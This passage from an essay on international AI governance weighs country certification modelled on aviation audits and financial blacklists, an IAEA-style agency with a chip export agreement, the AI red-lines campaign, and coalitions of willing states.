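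Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. International sanctions often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the restrictions. But if a very large market left the scheme, the remaining members would have to choose between trading with it and keeping their certificates, and Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter arrangement might then collapse.

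### How aviation audits and financial blacklists work

The proposal borrows from two organisations that have little power of their own. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether governments can oversee their airlines properly and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the FAA, the American aviation regulator, can restrict flights by airlines from a country that falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules.

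ICAO audited Thailand and found serious weaknesses in early 2015, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines within months. The FAA downgraded Thailand's rating that December. The Thai government created a new aviation regulator and made its international airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

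A good audit result doesn't oblige other countries to open their airports to the audited country's airlines. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train Kyrgyz officials, and ICAO later declared its safety concern resolved. The EU, which had banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, kept its ban.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" list and the most serious cases on a "black" list. Much of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks, which may ask for more paperwork, charge more or stop dealing with local banks. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

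There is fairly good evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF recommends. Listing can also change what governments do. Pakistan was on the grey list when one of its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing in 2020.

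The effect on crime is much less certain. The FATF found that the share of countries whose laws and regulations largely met its standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but that many of them still struggled to take effective action. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if countries passed the required laws but employed too few people to enforce them.

Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements linked to trade work best. The review covered 224 studies and found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, except those governing trade and finance. This gives the AI proposal only limited support, because a safety agreement with trade penalties is not a trade agreement. The review's more relevant finding is that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results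 in fields such as security and the environment.

A bigger difficulty with the comparison is the size of the countries involved. Thailand and Pakistan needed access to much larger markets. An AI scheme would have to be able to refuse a certificate to the United States, which has most of the leading developers. If the EU then banned products that included American AI, it would lose much of the software its own businesses use. The FATF has never put the United States on either list, although its evaluators found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies.

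Audits of governments can also miss dangerous products. The United States had scored well in ICAO's audits, but its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

### An inspectorate with control over chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes more direct checks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor developers and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also help countries share in the technology's benefits, giving those without frontier developers a reason to join.

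The penalty would come from a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", which would forbid its members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the new agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly lets countries export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. The chip agreement is meant to prevent "compute havens", whose weak rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money.

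Chips suit this purpose because very few companies can make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling chips helps only briefly, because new generations soon outperform them.

Inspectors would start with a register that tracked each chip from the factory to its destruction. They could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be busy.

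Inspectors could also visit data centres and check registered chips at random. If 5% of the chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Remote queries could show whether a chip was busy when it should have been idle, a possible sign of an undeclared training run, without revealing what it was computing.

Belfield expects international inspections and sanctions to develop slowly, starting with checks on whether companies have published what they promised. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its standard rules for inspections until the early 1970s. AI developers would release dozens of generations of models in that time.

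The IAEA's record shows the limits of inspecting only the sites a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had regularly visited. The agency later obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. AI inspectors would need similar powers if a country could hide chips or buy them through intermediaries.

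Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with the United States and its allies, without China. This would make the agency easier to set up, but its inspectors could not tell members what Chinese developers were doing, which is what many of them would most want to know. China also seems unlikely to support such a scheme. The World Internet Conference criticises existing export controls as "technological blockades" that leave less room for cooperation.

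The United States might not reserve its chips for countries that meet safety standards. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. A government has less reason to accept inspectors if it can buy chips without them.

### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

Governments could instead agree on a short list of things that nobody may build or do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked them to reach an agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed limits based on perplexity.

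The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any in particular. The examples cover both how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and what a system can do, such as the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Rivals can agree on parts of a short list while disagreeing about nearly everything else. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither accepted any way to verify this.

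Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest decisions. A ban on agents that can disrupt a power grid needs a test, a score that counts as a breach, and someone trusted to run the test.

| Proposal | What outsiders would check | What would follow a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A country's laws and its ability to enforce them | Lost exports, and perhaps lost access to chips |
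| Inspectorate and chip agreement | Developers, data centres and the location of chips | Lost access to the most advanced chips |
| Red lines | Whether anyone has built or done something on the list | Not yet decided |

Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal that would give governments until late 2027.

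### Why the leading powers refuse

The United States objects to outside control in principle. At the UN in September, Trump said that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month, his administration had tried to keep new American models even from British testers until it had tested them itself. The same government seems very unlikely to admit inspectors from an international agency.

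Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this refusal also makes sense given each country's self-interest. The United States has the most to lose from limits on its companies and can regulate them itself. They say China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

Both countries have some reason to worry that inspections would leak secrets. An inspector who learned how a company trained its best model could pass the method to a rival, and a file copied during an inspection could reach criminals. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Their proposal reduces this risk because each country's regulator would examine its own companies and the international body would examine only the regulator. But other countries would then have to trust a government's judgement of its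 own most valuable companies.

Software is also harder to verify than nuclear material. A finished model is a file that someone can copy in secret, while enriching uranium requires a large facility. Belfield replies that training a frontier model also requires a large facility. He estimates that the biggest training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

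Counting chips is a good way to monitor training, but not what happens afterwards. Inspectors can learn that a large training run took place, but not whether the model is dangerous, and they cannot track copies of an open-weight model. Better training methods may also produce the same abilities with far fewer chips, and Belfield accepts that large gains of this kind would weaken his case. A chip agreement might delay dangerous models and make the first ones easier to notice, but it could not keep the same capabilities scarce for long.

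### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore, probably after a crisis caused by AI. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed on conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

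The paper does not claim that a crisis would be enough. Covid-19 killed millions of people worldwide, yet governments competed for vaccines, argued about the virus's origin and created few lasting ways to deal with the next threat that crosses borders. From such cases, the paper infers that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers similarly, people trust the experts, and institutions already exist to coordinate the response.

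The break-in at Hugging Face in July met few of these conditions. It was alarming but did little lasting damage, and people could blame one company. American states responded with investigations and a lawsuit, while the UN was still asking for basic safeguards four months later. This fits the paper's argument, although one fairly minor incident is a weak test of it.

The paper explains the present deadlock well but is less convincing about the need for a crisis. Its three detailed case studies are all crises, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreements without one. One of its own examples suggests that a crisis is not always necessary. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, using a text American officials had drafted years earlier. No sudden disaster preceded the agreement, though it amended a treaty that already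 worked.

Wilkinson and colleagues' practical advice is sound even if their prediction is wrong. They want governments to draft treaties now, agree in advance on red lines that would trigger an emergency response, and give safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. If a model got out of control, diplomats could adapt an existing text instead of writing one from scratch.

### Agreements among willing states

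According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that an agreement is in every country's rational interest, as it was for nuclear risks. That may not be enough to make countries comply, because two countries can both gain from an agreement while each would gain more if only the other kept to it.

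A group of willing states could start without solving this for the whole world. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 with 16 members and no treaty, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest that a certification scheme could begin with a few countries and expand. This approach also suits the way governments now cooperate. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that states increasingly prefer to adapt existing institutions and that the United States has been moving towards non-binding agreements.

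Trade pressure can influence even the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows international inspectors into private chemical plants and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify it, partly to avoid losing exports. In the same decade, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. That convention had no comparable trade penalty, and it still has no inspectors.

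American AI companies might make a similar calculation if enough of their customers lived in countries that required certification. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea could agree to accept one another's test results, share incident reports, and buy AI for hospitals and government offices only from companies that had passed an independent evaluation. They would not need the consent of Washington or Beijing. These measures would be cheaper than banning American AI, and companies could comply without waiting for their own government to join.

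Such a group would still have little control over models that American or Chinese companies used only internally, and it could not stop an attack from outside its borders. The White House might also retaliate with tariffs, as Trump has already threatened to do over other digital rules. The group would have more influence if it included Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is unlikely to defy it over AI safety.
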